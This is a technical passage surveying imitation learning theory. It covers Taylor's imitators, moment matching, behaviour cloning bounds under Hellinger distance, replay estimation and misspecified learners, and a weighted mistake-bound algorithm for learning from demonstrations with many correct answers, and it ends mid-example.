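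Taylor's simplest example is a person who answers a question with a number. The imitator fits a normal distribution to the person's answers and draws its own answers from it. This copies the mean and variance of the answers and ignores everything else. In a more ambitious version, the imitator infers a reward function from the person's actions and pursues that reward with some randomness. She also suggested adding two scores, one for the probability the imitator gives to the person's actual behaviour and one for how well the averages match. If both are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true distribution gets the best expected score, then so is their sum. An exact copy still gets the best expected score, but the second score changes which errors an imperfect imitator tries hardest to avoid.

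Taylor was unsure whether this is safe. She wrote that a program may be acting dangerously to the extent that it doesn't do a task the way a person would. Even the normal distribution can be dangerous in this way. Suppose the number is how far to steer to the right of a fallen tree, and people answer 2 metres half the time and −2 metres the other half. The fitted distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so its most likely answers are near 0 and would hit the tree. Taylor hoped that an imitator's errors would at least not lead to edge instantiation, in which a program satisfies its objective in an extreme way that nobody intended.

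### Matching features

An imitator that matches rewards tries to make its reward-class distance to the demonstrator small, for a class R that contains the true reward. It does not need to identify the true reward. Swamy and colleagues trace this formulation to Abbeel and Ng (2004).

With linear rewards, this means matching the averages of features such as a driver's speed, distance to other cars and number of lane changes. If each feature's average over a run lies between 0 and 1, on the order of ln k/ε² recorded runs are enough to estimate k averages to within ε, by the same argument as for a finite class of rewards.

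Syed and Schapire (2007) turned the search for such a policy into a game. One player picks a policy π, and the other picks the reward under which π compares worst with the demonstrator π_E:

min over π of max over r in R of [J_r(π_E) − J_r(π)].

According to Renard and colleagues, Syed and Schapire's method updates the feature weights by repeated multiplication and produces a policy that provably does about as well as the demonstrator under the true reward. Each update requires approximately solving a full reinforcement learning problem, which can take a lot of computation.

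The gap in this game can be negative, meaning that the robot gets more reward than the demonstrator. This matters when we know that some features are good. If all the weights are non-negative and a robot can be both faster and smoother than its demonstrator, the worst-case gap is negative and the robot learns to surpass the demonstrator. If R also contains −r for every reward r, the worst-case gap is never below zero, so the robot can only aim to match the demonstrator.

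### Three kinds of moments

A moment is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour. Swamy and colleagues compare three ways of matching a demonstrator's moments, which differ in what the learner needs access to. In the table, H is the number of steps in a run, the reward at each step is at most 1 in absolute value, and ε is the matching error as a fraction of the largest value the functions can take. The bounds omit constants.

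| What the learner matches | What it needs besides recordings | Bound on the loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, in its own runs | the environment or a simulator | εH |
| Its own future rewards (Q_π), in the demonstrator's states | nothing | εH² |
| The demonstrator's future rewards (Q_π_E), in its own states | the environment, and a demonstrator who answers questions | εkH |

The first bound comes from adding up an error of ε over H steps. For the second, Swamy and colleagues apply the performance difference lemma to the demonstrator's runs, which makes the loss a sum over the demonstrator's steps of the difference in Q_π between the demonstrator's action and the learner's. Since Q_π adds up future rewards, it can be as large as H, so a relative error of ε adds as much as εH to the loss at each of H steps. The third bound uses the lemma in the other direction, and k is the most that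 one action can gain or lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

The mountain path illustrates the difference if we fix its length at H = 100 steps. The robot earns 1 per step until it falls, and nothing after that. Suppose a learner steps off with probability 0.1 at the first step and otherwise copies the demonstrator. Its error averaged over the demonstrator's 100 steps is only ε = 0.001, but it loses 0.1 · 100 = 10, which is εH². Comparing rewards in the learner's own runs would reveal the problem, because its average reward per step is 0.9 instead of 1. To reduce that difference to 0.001, the learner would have to lower its probability of falling to 0.001, which would reduce its loss to 0.1, or εH.

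Answers from the demonstrator help if mistakes are easy to undo. If the robot can climb back onto the path at the next step, k is 1 and the third bound is εH. If it can never climb back after a fall, k is about H and the bound is εH² again.

However, the same ε can be much harder to reach for rewards than for actions. A learner that steps off the path with probability 0.001 at every step loses about 4.9 in reward over 100 steps, or 0.049 per step. To reduce the loss to 0.001 per step, it needs an error rate of about 0.00002. Swamy and colleagues prove that when mistakes are permanent, the error rate in choosing actions may have to shrink in proportion to 1/H, however the learner gets its feedback.

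Matching rewards can also require much more search. In an environment that branches like a tree, with two actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible runs, and a learner that matches rewards may have to search all of them. A learner that learns in the states the demonstrator visits only has to choose between two actions 20 times.

The choice of moments can matter more than the rate. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, where the demonstrator passed trees on either side. Learners that matched the average action flew into a tree, as in the steering example, even when they could ask the demonstrator what to do in new states. A learner got through when its moments measured whether it was swerving away from the trees, in either direction.

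### How good is plain copying?

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions from recordings, usually by minimising log loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with log loss can do much better than the second row of the table suggests. Cloning falls under that row, where the lost reward grows with the square of the horizon.

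They treat each whole run as a single outcome. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for all candidate policies, so minimising log loss over all the steps is maximum likelihood for whole runs. Let h² be the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions over runs. If the demonstrator's policy is in the class Π, then after n recorded runs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

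h² ≤ 2 · ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

Their main theorem is for a deterministic demonstrator, who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 4R · h².

Let ρ be the probability that the learner, acting on its own, takes at least one action that the demonstrator would not take.

1. A run with no disagreement is at most as likely under the learner as under the demonstrator, because its probability is the demonstrator's multiplied by the learner's probability of choosing each of those actions.
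2. These runs have total probability 1 under the demonstrator and 1 − ρ under the learner. The learner therefore gives up a probability of ρ, on runs worth at most R each, and loses at most ρR.
3. Runs with a disagreement have probability 0 under the demonstrator, so they contribute exactly ρ to the sum of (√p − √q)². Hence ρ ≤ h².

The loss is therefore at most R · h², without the factor of 4. Foster and colleagues remark that the inequality would be trivial with total variation in place of h². Squared Hellinger distance is useful because it shrinks like 1/n under maximum likelihood.

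We already knew that the loss shrinks as fast as the squared Hellinger distance when the demonstrator is perfect. This theorem gives the same rate for demonstrators who make mistakes, as long as they always make the same mistake in the same situation.

The number of steps, H, doesn't appear in the theorem, but the bound can still depend on it through R or the size of the policy class. ln|Π| grows in proportion to H if each step has its own parameters, but need not grow with H if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. The table shows how the bound on the loss depends on H in each case.

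| | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | no dependence | H |
| Reward up to 1 at every step | H | H² |

For example, suppose there are a million candidate policies with shared parameters, the total reward is at most 1, and δ = 0.05. Foster and colleagues' bound is 8 · ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, so 14,000 recorded runs guarantee a loss of at most about 0.01, regardless of how many steps each run has.

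This is compatible with the εH² bound, because ε is an average over steps. The learner that falls with probability 0.1 at the first step has an average error of 0.001, but a tenth of its runs contain a disagreement. Log loss limits the share of runs with any disagreement to order 1/n. If all the disagreement happens at one step, the average error per step is of order 1/(nH), so εH² is of order H/n.

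When rewards arrive at every step, the rate H/n is the best possible in general. Foster and colleagues construct problems with only two candidate policies in which no method does better, even if it can question the demonstrator and each mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1. They also show that questioning the demonstrator can still help if each step has separate parameters.

### Demonstrators who act at random

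A person may do different things in the same situation. For such a demonstrator, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

√(6σ² · h²) + a term of order R · h², up to logarithmic factors.

Here σ² is the expected sum of the squared advantages of the demonstrator's actions over a run. It is at most the variance of the demonstrator's total reward. If σ² is positive, the loss may shrink only like 1/√n. With rewards at every step, learning anything useful can take on the order of H² runs, which is provably unavoidable in the worst case.

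Cloning never uses the reward, but the reward affects how fast the loss shrinks, through σ². Suppose a writer picks at random between two equally good phrasings. Every advantage is zero, so σ² is zero, and the loss shrinks almost as fast as it would for a deterministic writer. If the writer's random choices make some texts much better than others, σ² is large.

But even if σ² is zero, the learner needs more data for a larger policy class, and the class has to describe how the writer chooses between phrasings. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, while the second action, which can correct a bad first one, is easy to learn. A learner with only recordings needs a number of runs proportional to the complexity of the first step. If it can question the demonstrator, it doesn't need to learn the first step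 well, and the number of runs no longer depends on that complexity. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it isolates the extra data needed to copy behaviour that doesn't matter. Joshi and colleagues avoid needing this extra data by assuming a small class of possible rewards instead.

### What happened in experiments

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction about the horizon by training networks to clone other networks. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1, and varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beam Rider. In the walking task, the clone's loss hardly depended on the horizon. In Beam Rider, the clone did slightly better in longer games. The researchers suggest that this is because a longer run contains more examples of the expert's actions.

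In a third task, a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The loss grew with the horizon even though the model shared its parameters across steps. Longer sequences make the task harder, and the size of the expert network's weights also grew. The researchers used this size as a rough measure of the expert's complexity. The growth fits the theory, since a more complex expert requires a larger policy class.

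They also tracked the estimated Hellinger distance while a walker was training. The distance predicted the walker's reward well with both log loss and squared error. The loss on held-out recordings predicted reward well only with log loss. With squared error, some policies had about the same held-out loss but very different rewards.

Continuous actions are a problem for this analysis. If the demonstrator turns a wheel by 10 degrees and the learner turns it by 10.001, the TV between their actions is 1, although no reasonable reward would change much. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) analyse a common remedy, rounding actions to a finite set of values. They show that cloning then keeps its good dependence on the sample size, and that rounding adds error that grows only polynomially with the horizon. This requires the environment to damp small disturbances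 and the policy's action probabilities to change smoothly with the state. Without smoothness, rounding that is accurate on the demonstrator's own actions can still lead to a large loss.

### Does it take more data to match behaviour as well?

The same inverse reinforcement learning method can achieve either kind of closeness. Renard and colleagues recover a reward from demonstrations, using the entropy bonus described earlier. They prove that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to find a reward under which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal. They also prove that on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples are enough to make the best policy for that reward ε-close to the demonstrator's in TV. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 10,000.

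The second result follows from the first because the entropy bonus links the demonstrator's shortfall to its KL divergence from the best policy. If the demonstrator visits every state often enough, a shortfall of order ε² guarantees a TV of order ε in every state. Substituting ε² for ε in the first result's 1/ε² gives 1/ε⁴.

Both results are upper bounds, so they don't show that matching behaviour takes more data than matching rewards. A better proof or method might guarantee closeness in TV with order 1/ε² samples, and Renard and colleagues don't prove a lower bound to rule this out. Their samples come from a simulator, so the bounds don't cover how many demonstrations are needed, although errors in estimating the demonstrator's feature averages would affect the recovered reward.

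The two guarantees also differ when no reward in the class explains the demonstrator exactly. If the demonstrator is 0.01 short of optimal under the best reward in the class, that shortfall adds 0.01 to the first guarantee but about √0.01 = 0.1 to the second.

### When matching copies chance events

If the reward class contains every bounded reward, matching rewards means matching the expert's visit frequencies in total variation distance. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can be worse than behavioural cloning, because the frequencies recorded in the demonstrations are partly due to chance.

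For example, suppose a demonstrator's first action leads to a meadow or a forest with equal probability, and the run stays there until the end. A second action, which the demonstrator never takes, always leads to the forest. In 100 recordings, 55 runs happen to end in the forest. A learner can reproduce this frequency by taking the second action 10% of the time, since 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. This adds 0.1 to the TV at the first step and removes 0.05 at every later step, so it improves the overall match in runs of four or more steps. If the meadow gives a reward of 1 per step and the forest gives none, the learner's expected reward is 0.05 lower than the demonstrator's at every step after the first. Behaviour cloning would copy the only action in the recordings and match the demonstrator's expected reward.

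In other environments, cloning does worse. If the recordings don't cover a state, cloning gives the policy no basis for choosing an action there. A learner that matches frequencies and has a simulator can find which action leads back to states the recordings cover.

Replay estimation combines the two methods. The learner clones the demonstrator, runs the clone many times in a simulator, and uses these runs to estimate visit frequencies wherever it can predict the demonstrator's actions well. It uses the recorded frequencies everywhere else. It then looks for the policy that best matches the combined estimate. In the forest example, the simulated frequencies would be close to 50%, so the learner would gain little by taking the second action.

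The table gives the bounds for S states, n recorded runs of H steps and a deterministic demonstrator, and omits constants and logarithms. The bound for cloning contains H² because the policy may differ at every step.

| Method | Bound on the loss | S = 10, H = 100, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | S · H² / n | 1 |
| Matching recorded frequencies | H · √(S/n) | 1 |
| Replay estimation | the smaller of S · H^{3/2} / n and H · √(S/n) | 0.1 |

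In a simulated walking task with runs of about 1,000 steps, replay estimation performed nearly as well as the expert after twelve demonstrations, while matching the recorded data directly made little progress. The simulation is almost deterministic, so the method seems to help even when there is little randomness.

### When the learner cannot copy the demonstrator

So far, the learner has been able to follow the demonstrator's policy. But a robot that learns from a person has a different body, and a self-driving car may not recognise the hand signals that a human driver sees. The learner then cannot avoid some mistakes, and it has to learn which ones lose a lot of reward.

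Suppose the demonstrator runs along the mountain path. A robot that runs steps off 1% of the time, while a robot that walks never does. With the earlier discount factor of 0.99, running has a value of 49.75 and walking has a value of 100. In each state on the path, the TV distance from the demonstrator is at most 0.01 for the running robot and 1 for the walking robot. Matching actions therefore favours running, even though walking earns more reward for staying on the path.

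Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study what is possible in this setting. If we know how the environment works, a tournament between policies can find one whose loss is at most

6/(1 − γ) · (the smallest TV between the demonstrator's occupancy measure and that of any available policy),

plus a sampling error of order √(ln|Π|/N)/(1 − γ), where N is the number of recorded state-action pairs. The loss grows only in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). But the tournament compares every pair of policies, and a million policies make about 500 billion pairs. They also cite a result that without further assumptions, any method may need a number of queries proportional to the number of policies, which can be as large as 2^H.

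Their practical method assumes that the policy class is flexible enough. Take any policy in the class and any reward in R, and consider how much the policy could improve in the demonstrator's states if it could choose any action. Now consider how much it could improve using only policies in the class. The largest average difference between the two, over all such policies and rewards, is the completeness error c. After n rounds of the game between policies and rewards, and with unlimited demonstrations, the loss is at most

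H · c + H² · ε + H · √(ln|R|/n),

where ε is the error in optimising the policy. The learner can reduce the last two terms with more computation, but not the first. The completeness error can be as large as H, so the bound is linear in the horizon only if c stays small. A larger class of rewards can increase both c and ln|R|, so protecting against more rewards costs more here too.

To keep the search manageable, the method starts practice runs from states in the recordings. This can waste effort when the learner can't reach those states. For example, a robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from other policies that the robot can follow, such as earlier imperfect attempts by a similar robot. In their simulated tasks, including a maze with a barrier across the demonstrator's route, this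 helped when the extra states covered those that the best policy available to the learner would visit.

### When risk matters

A learner can match the demonstrator's value under every reward that depends on the state and action, and still take different risks. Suppose a coin flip gives a player 0 or 1, and the player may then take another 1 or leave it. The demonstrator takes it only after getting 0, so the total is always 1. A learner that ignores the flip and takes the second 1 half the time has the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator, as long as the state at the second decision doesn't record the flip. It therefore has the same value under every such reward, but its total is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 a quarter of the time.

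*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes matching the whole distribution of total reward, using the Wasserstein distance. In the coin example, this distance is 0.5, since the learner's total is off by 1 half the time. Every policy that ignores the flip has the same distance, so making the second choice more or less often doesn't help. To do better, the learner has to remember how much reward it has received so far. Lazzati and Metelli's methods round this running total to a grid and include it in the state.

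A Wasserstein distance of at most ε limits the difference in value, and it also limits the difference between the averages over the worst 5% of runs to ε/0.05, or 20ε. Lazzati and Metelli chose this distance over TV because achieving a small TV can require far too much data. They construct problems with S states and H steps in which the expected TV between the two distributions of total reward is still at least 0.18 after (S − 1)^{H−1} − 1 demonstrations, even if the learner knows both the reward and the environment. With 11 states and 10 steps, that is almost a billion demonstrations.

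A learner that knows the reward and the environment needs only on the order of H²/ε² demonstrations to match the expert's return distribution in Wasserstein distance, regardless of the number of states S and actions A. If it doesn't know the environment, the bound grows like S · H⁶/ε³. If it knows the environment but not the reward, on the order of S · A · H³/ε² demonstrations, up to logarithms, are enough to match the return distribution under every reward at once. However, this last result doesn't include an efficient method for finding such a policy.

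The methods for known rewards were tested on 50 small random environments whose demonstrators acted on memory of the past. With 10,000 demonstrations, the version that doesn't require the environment to be known had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.005, compared with 0.068 for behaviour cloning without memory. When the demonstrators had no memory, cloning did slightly better, at 0.003 against 0.004, without using the reward. Cloning is meant to match the distribution of whole runs, and if it does, it also matches the distribution of total reward for any reward function.

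## Can a learner do as well as a demonstrator it cannot copy?

The guarantees for behaviour cloning require a small policy class that contains the demonstrator's policy. This is a strong assumption when a maths problem can have millions of correct written solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation. Joshi and colleagues study what a learner can do if it knows something about what makes an answer correct but nothing about the demonstrator's habits.

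The learner sees m questions, each with one answer from the demonstrator π_E, and no rewards. It must find a policy whose value is at most ε below the demonstrator's. There are two assumptions it could rely on:

- **Demonstrator class:** π_E belongs to a known class of policies Π, and the reward can be anything.
- **Reward class:** the true reward belongs to a known class R of functions with values between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator can be anything.

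### Why the reward assumption is weaker

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and say that a reward accepts the answers to which it gives a 1. If the true reward accepts at least one answer to every question, an optimal demonstrator gives only answers that the true reward accepts.

A small reward class can be compatible with very many optimal demonstrators. If R contains only one reward, and that reward accepts ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, then ln|R| is 0. But 10^1000 demonstrators give one fixed correct answer to each question, so ln|Π| is at least 2,300. If demonstrators can also vary their answers, Π is infinite.

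Going from policies to rewards causes no such growth. For each policy in Π, Joshi and colleagues define an artificial reward that is 1 for answers the policy gives with nonzero probability and 0 for all others, so there are at most |Π| of these rewards. The true reward may not be one of them, but the demonstrator's artificial reward can be used in its place. If a learner has value 1 − ε under this artificial reward, then with probability 1 − ε it gives an answer the demonstrator might have given. An optimal demonstrator gives only optimal answers, so the learner loses nothing on those answers and at most 1 on the rest, and its loss under the true reward is at most ε.

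Any method that can learn from optimal demonstrations when there are N possible rewards can therefore learn when there are N possible demonstrators, using the same amount of data. The argument fails if the demonstrator makes mistakes. If 1% of the demonstrator's answers to a question are wrong, the artificial reward also counts those answers as correct, so a learner could earn it by giving only wrong answers.

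### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Maximum likelihood works well if Π is small and contains the demonstrator. In the version of the guarantee that Joshi and colleagues use, the squared Hellinger distance H² between the fitted policy and the demonstrator is then at most 6 · ln(2|Π|/δ)/m with probability at least 1 − δ. For an optimal demonstrator, even one that varies its answers, the learner loses at most H² in value. This is because the learner loses reward only on answers that the demonstrator never gives, as with a deterministic demonstrator. For any other demonstrator, the loss is at most H, by the TV bound.

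With a million policies and δ = 0.05, keeping the loss to at most 0.01 takes about 10,500 demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator and about a million from an arbitrary one. Joshi and colleagues also adapt Foster and colleagues' Hellinger analysis to get an intermediate bound. If the demonstrator's value is Δ below the best possible, this bound on the loss is of order √(Δ · ln(|Π|/δ)/m), plus a term that shrinks like 1/m up to a logarithmic factor.

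### Two ways maximum likelihood can fail

A learner that knows only a reward class has to construct a policy class before it can maximise likelihood. Joshi and colleagues show that two natural ways to do this can both fail, even when there are only two rewards and the demonstrator is always right.

The first construction includes every policy that is optimal for some reward in R. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and R contains two rewards. One accepts only 0 for every question, and the other accepts both answers. The true reward is the one that accepts only 0, so the demonstrator always answers 0.

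A policy maximises the likelihood if it answers 0 to every question in the sample, whatever it answers elsewhere. One such policy answers 0 to those questions and 1 to all others. It is in the class because the second reward accepts all its answers, so it is a maximum likelihood policy. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely questions, its accuracy is at most 1%. More data would help for this set of questions, but for any sample size there is a larger set on which the policy does just as badly.

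The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, so a good tie-breaking rule would fix this example. A real network trained only on 0s would probably answer 0 to new questions too, but because of how it generalises, which the likelihood does not guarantee.

The second construction has no ties. For each reward, it includes one policy, which chooses uniformly among the answers that reward accepts. This makes Π as small as R, but it may leave out the demonstrator. Suppose there is one question, for which reward r₁ accepts 100 answers and r₂ accepts 101, with only one answer in common. The true reward is r₂, and the demonstrator always gives the common answer. This answer has probability 1/100 under the first policy and 1/101 under the second, so maximum likelihood picks the first, which is right 1% of the time. More data widens the gap between the likelihoods, and after 1,000 demonstrations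 the wrong policy's is about 21,000 times as high.

The second construction still gives a weaker guarantee. If no reward accepts more than κ answers to a question, about ln(|R|/δ)/ε demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator are enough for the fitted policy to give a correct answer with probability at least 1/κ on all but a fraction ε of questions. That could be useful to someone who can sample many answers and check them, but for essays κ is far too large for this to be practical.

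### Answering without knowing which reward is true

Joshi and colleagues first consider a harder version of the problem, in which questions arrive one at a time. The learner answers each one and then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator, but it doesn't find out whether its own answer was also correct.

A simple learner discards every reward that rejects a demonstration and gives the answer accepted by the largest number of remaining rewards. It solves both examples above, because in each case both rewards accept the demonstrator's answer. It makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes, because it makes a mistake only when no answer is acceptable to all the remaining rewards, and the demonstration then eliminates at least one of them.

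In ordinary classification, where each question has one correct answer, a majority vote makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half the candidates. When a question has several correct answers, the rewards that accepted the learner's wrong answer may also accept the demonstration, in which case the mistake eliminates none of them. Some reward classes force a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

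The better algorithm gives each reward a weight, which starts at 1. For each question, it does the following:

1. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the rewards that accept it. Give the answer with the largest total.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer. Set the weight of every reward that rejects it to 0.
3. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's.
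4. Leave the weight unchanged if the reward accepts both answers.

The doubling is new. When a reward rejects the learner's answer, the learner can't tell whether that reward is the true one. Its answer could be a mistake, so it gives that reward more influence over future answers.

Here is a run with seven rewards, three questions, and two possible answers, A and B. The true reward, r₁, accepts only A, so the demonstrator always answers A.

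| Reward | Accepts on question 1 | On question 2 | On question 3 | Starting weight | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ (true) | A | A | A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| r₂ and r₃, each | B | A, B | A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r₄ and r₅, each | A, B | B | A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r₆ and r₇, each | A, B | A, B | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total weight | | | | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

On question 1, the rewards that accept A have total weight 5 and those that accept B have total weight 6, so the learner wrongly answers B. The demonstration eliminates r₂ and r₃, and the weight of r₁ doubles. On question 2, the totals are tied at 4. Suppose the learner picks B and is wrong again. The weight of r₁ then rises to 4. On question 3, the totals are 4 for A and 2 for B, so the learner answers correctly.

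The majority rule would get all three questions wrong. If we extended the pattern to 2,001 rewards and 1,000 questions, it would get all 1,000 wrong, while the weighted algorithm would still make at most two mistakes.

### Proof of the mistake bound

The algorithm never makes more than log₂|R| mistakes. The proof compares the weight of the true reward with the total weight.

The total weight never increases. Before an update, let a be the total weight of the rewards that accept the demonstrator's answer but not the learner's, b the weight of those that accept only the learner's, and c the weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the largest total weight, which means b + c ≥ a + c, so b ≥ a. Doubling adds a to the total weight, while setting weights to 0 removes at least b.

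The true reward accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to 0. It doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed the total weight, and the total is at most its starting value |R|. Hence 2^M ≤ |R|, or

M ≤ log₂|R|.

For a million rewards, this is at most 19 mistakes, regardless of the number of questions or possible answers. No deterministic learner can improve on this bound in general. If R contains every way of assigning one of two answers to each of n questions, it has 2^n rewards, and an opponent can force n mistakes by always revealing the answer the learner did not give.

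### From mistakes to sample size

To learn from a fixed sample of m demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues run the algorithm through it once and keep the policy from every round. The final policy answers each new question with one of these m policies, chosen at random. In training, each policy answered a question it had not seen before, so it was as likely to make a mistake as on any new question. The m error rates therefore add up to the expected number of training mistakes, which is at most log₂|R|. The final policy's expected loss is the average of these rates, so it is at most log₂|R|/m. With a million rewards and 2,000 demonstrations, this is at most 0.01.

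For rewards between 0 and 1 and imperfect demonstrators, the algorithm uses a gentler update. An answer's shortfall under r is the best reward available for the question minus the answer's reward. The algorithm multiplies the weight of r by

(1 + γ)^(learner's shortfall) · (1 − γ)^(demonstrator's shortfall),

where γ is a step size. With 0–1 rewards and γ = 1, this is the doubling and zeroing from before. A smaller γ prevents one bad demonstration from eliminating the true reward. For γ up to 1/2, the learner's total shortfall is at most (1 + 2γ) times the demonstrator's, plus log₂|R|/γ.

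The statistical theorem follows from this. If the demonstrator is optimal, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) ≤ (16 · ln|R| + 12 · ln(2/δ)) / m.

If the demonstrator's value is up to Δ below the best possible, the loss is at most of order

√(Δ · ln(|R|/δ) / m) + ln(|R|/δ) / m.

With a million rewards and δ = 0.05, reaching a loss of 0.01 takes about 26,500 demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator. With Δ = 0.1, the paper's constants give about 3 million. An optimal demonstrator doesn't have to follow a fixed policy. It may choose among the correct answers in any way, including in response to earlier questions, as long as the questions are drawn independently.

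The method is similar to Syed and Schapire's, which also updates weights on rewards multiplicatively. Joshi and colleagues estimate that Syed and Schapire's analysis, adapted to single-step problems, gives a loss of order √(ln(|R|/δ)/m) whether or not the demonstrator is optimal, so it lacks the new bound's faster rate for optimal demonstrators. The older method must also estimate the current policy's value under every reward before each update, so it goes through the data many times, but it covers problems with many steps and random transitions.

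The slower rate for imperfect demonstrators is unavoidable if the learner gives one answer. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove this in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, using a single question with two answers, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε. To come within ε of the demonstrator, the learner must learn which answer is more common, which takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. For ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, it takes about 1,700.

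If the learner may give two answers and receives the better reward of the two, it can give both and needs no data at all. Chakraborty and Ma show that this holds much more generally. With k ≥ 2 answers, on the order of

(ln|R| / ln k + ln(1/δ)) / ε

demonstrations are enough for any demonstrator, however bad. Joshi and colleagues had shown a similar gain from extra answers for optimal demonstrators and left the general case open.

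### Why matching the distribution is impossible

The small class R gives the learner no information about how a demonstrator chooses among correct answers. Suppose R contains one reward, which accepts both 0 and 1 for every question. Every policy then has value 1, so the learner needs no data to match the demonstrator's value.

A learner cannot always match the demonstrator's distribution. Suppose the demonstrator fixed its answer to each question in advance by flipping a coin. If the learner's sample consists of m draws from 2m equally likely questions, at least half the questions are missing. On a missing question, the learner's expected TV from the demonstrator is 1/2 whatever probabilities it chooses. The average TV over all questions is therefore at least 1/4. The average KL divergence from the demonstrator to the learner is also at least 1/4, and the divergence in the other direction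 can be infinite.

A larger sample would be enough for this set of questions, but we could then choose a set too large for that sample. No sample size works for every distribution of questions, so any method that succeeds for every small reward class must do so without cloning the demonstrator.

The learner must also do this without identifying the true reward. In the example where one reward accepts only 0 and the other accepts both answers, a demonstrator who always answers 0 never reveals which reward is true. The algorithm answers 0, which is correct under both. In general, it keeps its loss small under every reward in R for which the demonstrator is good enough. With Δ = 1 this means all of R, so the theorem bounds a one-sided version of the reward-class distance. In the coin-flip example that distance is 0, although the TV is at least 1/4.

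### Infinite reward classes

The bounds depend on ln|R|, so they give no guarantee for infinite classes. Rounding a network's parameters to 32 bits makes the class finite, but Joshi and colleagues call this crude and leave a better treatment open. Several papers took up this problem in 2026.

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold extend the algorithm to an infinite list of possibilities in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), by giving later possibilities smaller starting weights and adding them gradually. If the i-th possibility starts with weight 1/(i(i + 1)) and the learner considers the first 2^t possibilities at round t, it makes at most 28 mistakes when the thousandth possibility is the true one. They study a learner that must produce new strings from an unknown language, and note that the result also covers infinite lists of rewards.

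In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) find the exact number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case, for any class of 0–1 rewards. They define this number through a game between the learner and an opponent, played on a tree. It is at most log₂|R| for finite classes, and it can be finite for infinite classes too. When it is finite, the number of demonstrations needed still grows only like 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

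Some infinite classes are much harder. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. One reward accepts 2 and 3 for every question. Each of the others accepts 1 for every question, along with either 2 or 3, and which of the two it accepts can vary arbitrarily from question to question. A learner that could see all the correct answers to a single question would know whether 1 is always correct, and could then answer every question correctly.

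But suppose the demonstrator never answers 1. The learner sees a patternless list of 2s and 3s, which fits both kinds of reward. If the learner answers 1 to a new question with probability p, it is wrong with probability p under the first reward. Under the others, it has to guess the pattern whenever it doesn't answer 1, so it is wrong with probability (1 − p)/2 on average. The larger of these two probabilities is at least 1/3, no matter how much data the learner has.

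Hanneke and colleagues determine exactly which classes of rewards are learnable from demonstrations when each question has at most ℓ correct answers. If a learner sees only answers that are correct under several rewards, it cannot tell which reward is the true one, so it has to satisfy all of them. They prove that demonstrations are enough exactly when a learner shown the full set of correct answers to each question could learn the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 rewards from the class. Even then, reaching error ε may take a number of demonstrations that grows like 1/ε^ℓ. With three correct answers per question, reducing the error tenfold can take a thousand times as many demonstrations.

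### Computation, single steps and a wrong class

The algorithm is not practical as it stands. It stores a weight for every reward, and the number of rewards grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It also has to find the best of all possible answers, and a language model has too many to check one by one. The theorems cover only the number of demonstrations, not this computation. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions could run on real models, but report no experiments. They also leave open which reward class to use for a language model, since developers usually start with a pretrained policy rather than a set of candidate rewards.

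Treating a whole sequence as a single action works whenever each step has a predictable effect, as in text, but not for a robot whose next move should depend on whether it has just slipped.

The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in R. If it isn't, the bound for imperfect demonstrators still holds for every reward in R, but Pour and colleagues object that this may not be very useful. The reward in R that accepts the most demonstrations may also accept many wrong answers, so a learner that does well under it may still answer incorrectly.

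They give an example with one question, asked repeatedly, and three possible answers. R contains three rewards, each of which rejects a different answer. The demonstrator gives each answer a third of the time. The learner must give some answer at least a third of the time, say answer 1. Suppose that only 1 is correct in the rounds where the demonstrator gives it, and that 2 and 3 are correct in all other rounds. A learner that answers 1 with probability p is then wrong with probability

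(2/3) · p + (1/3) · (1 − p) = 1/3 + p/3,

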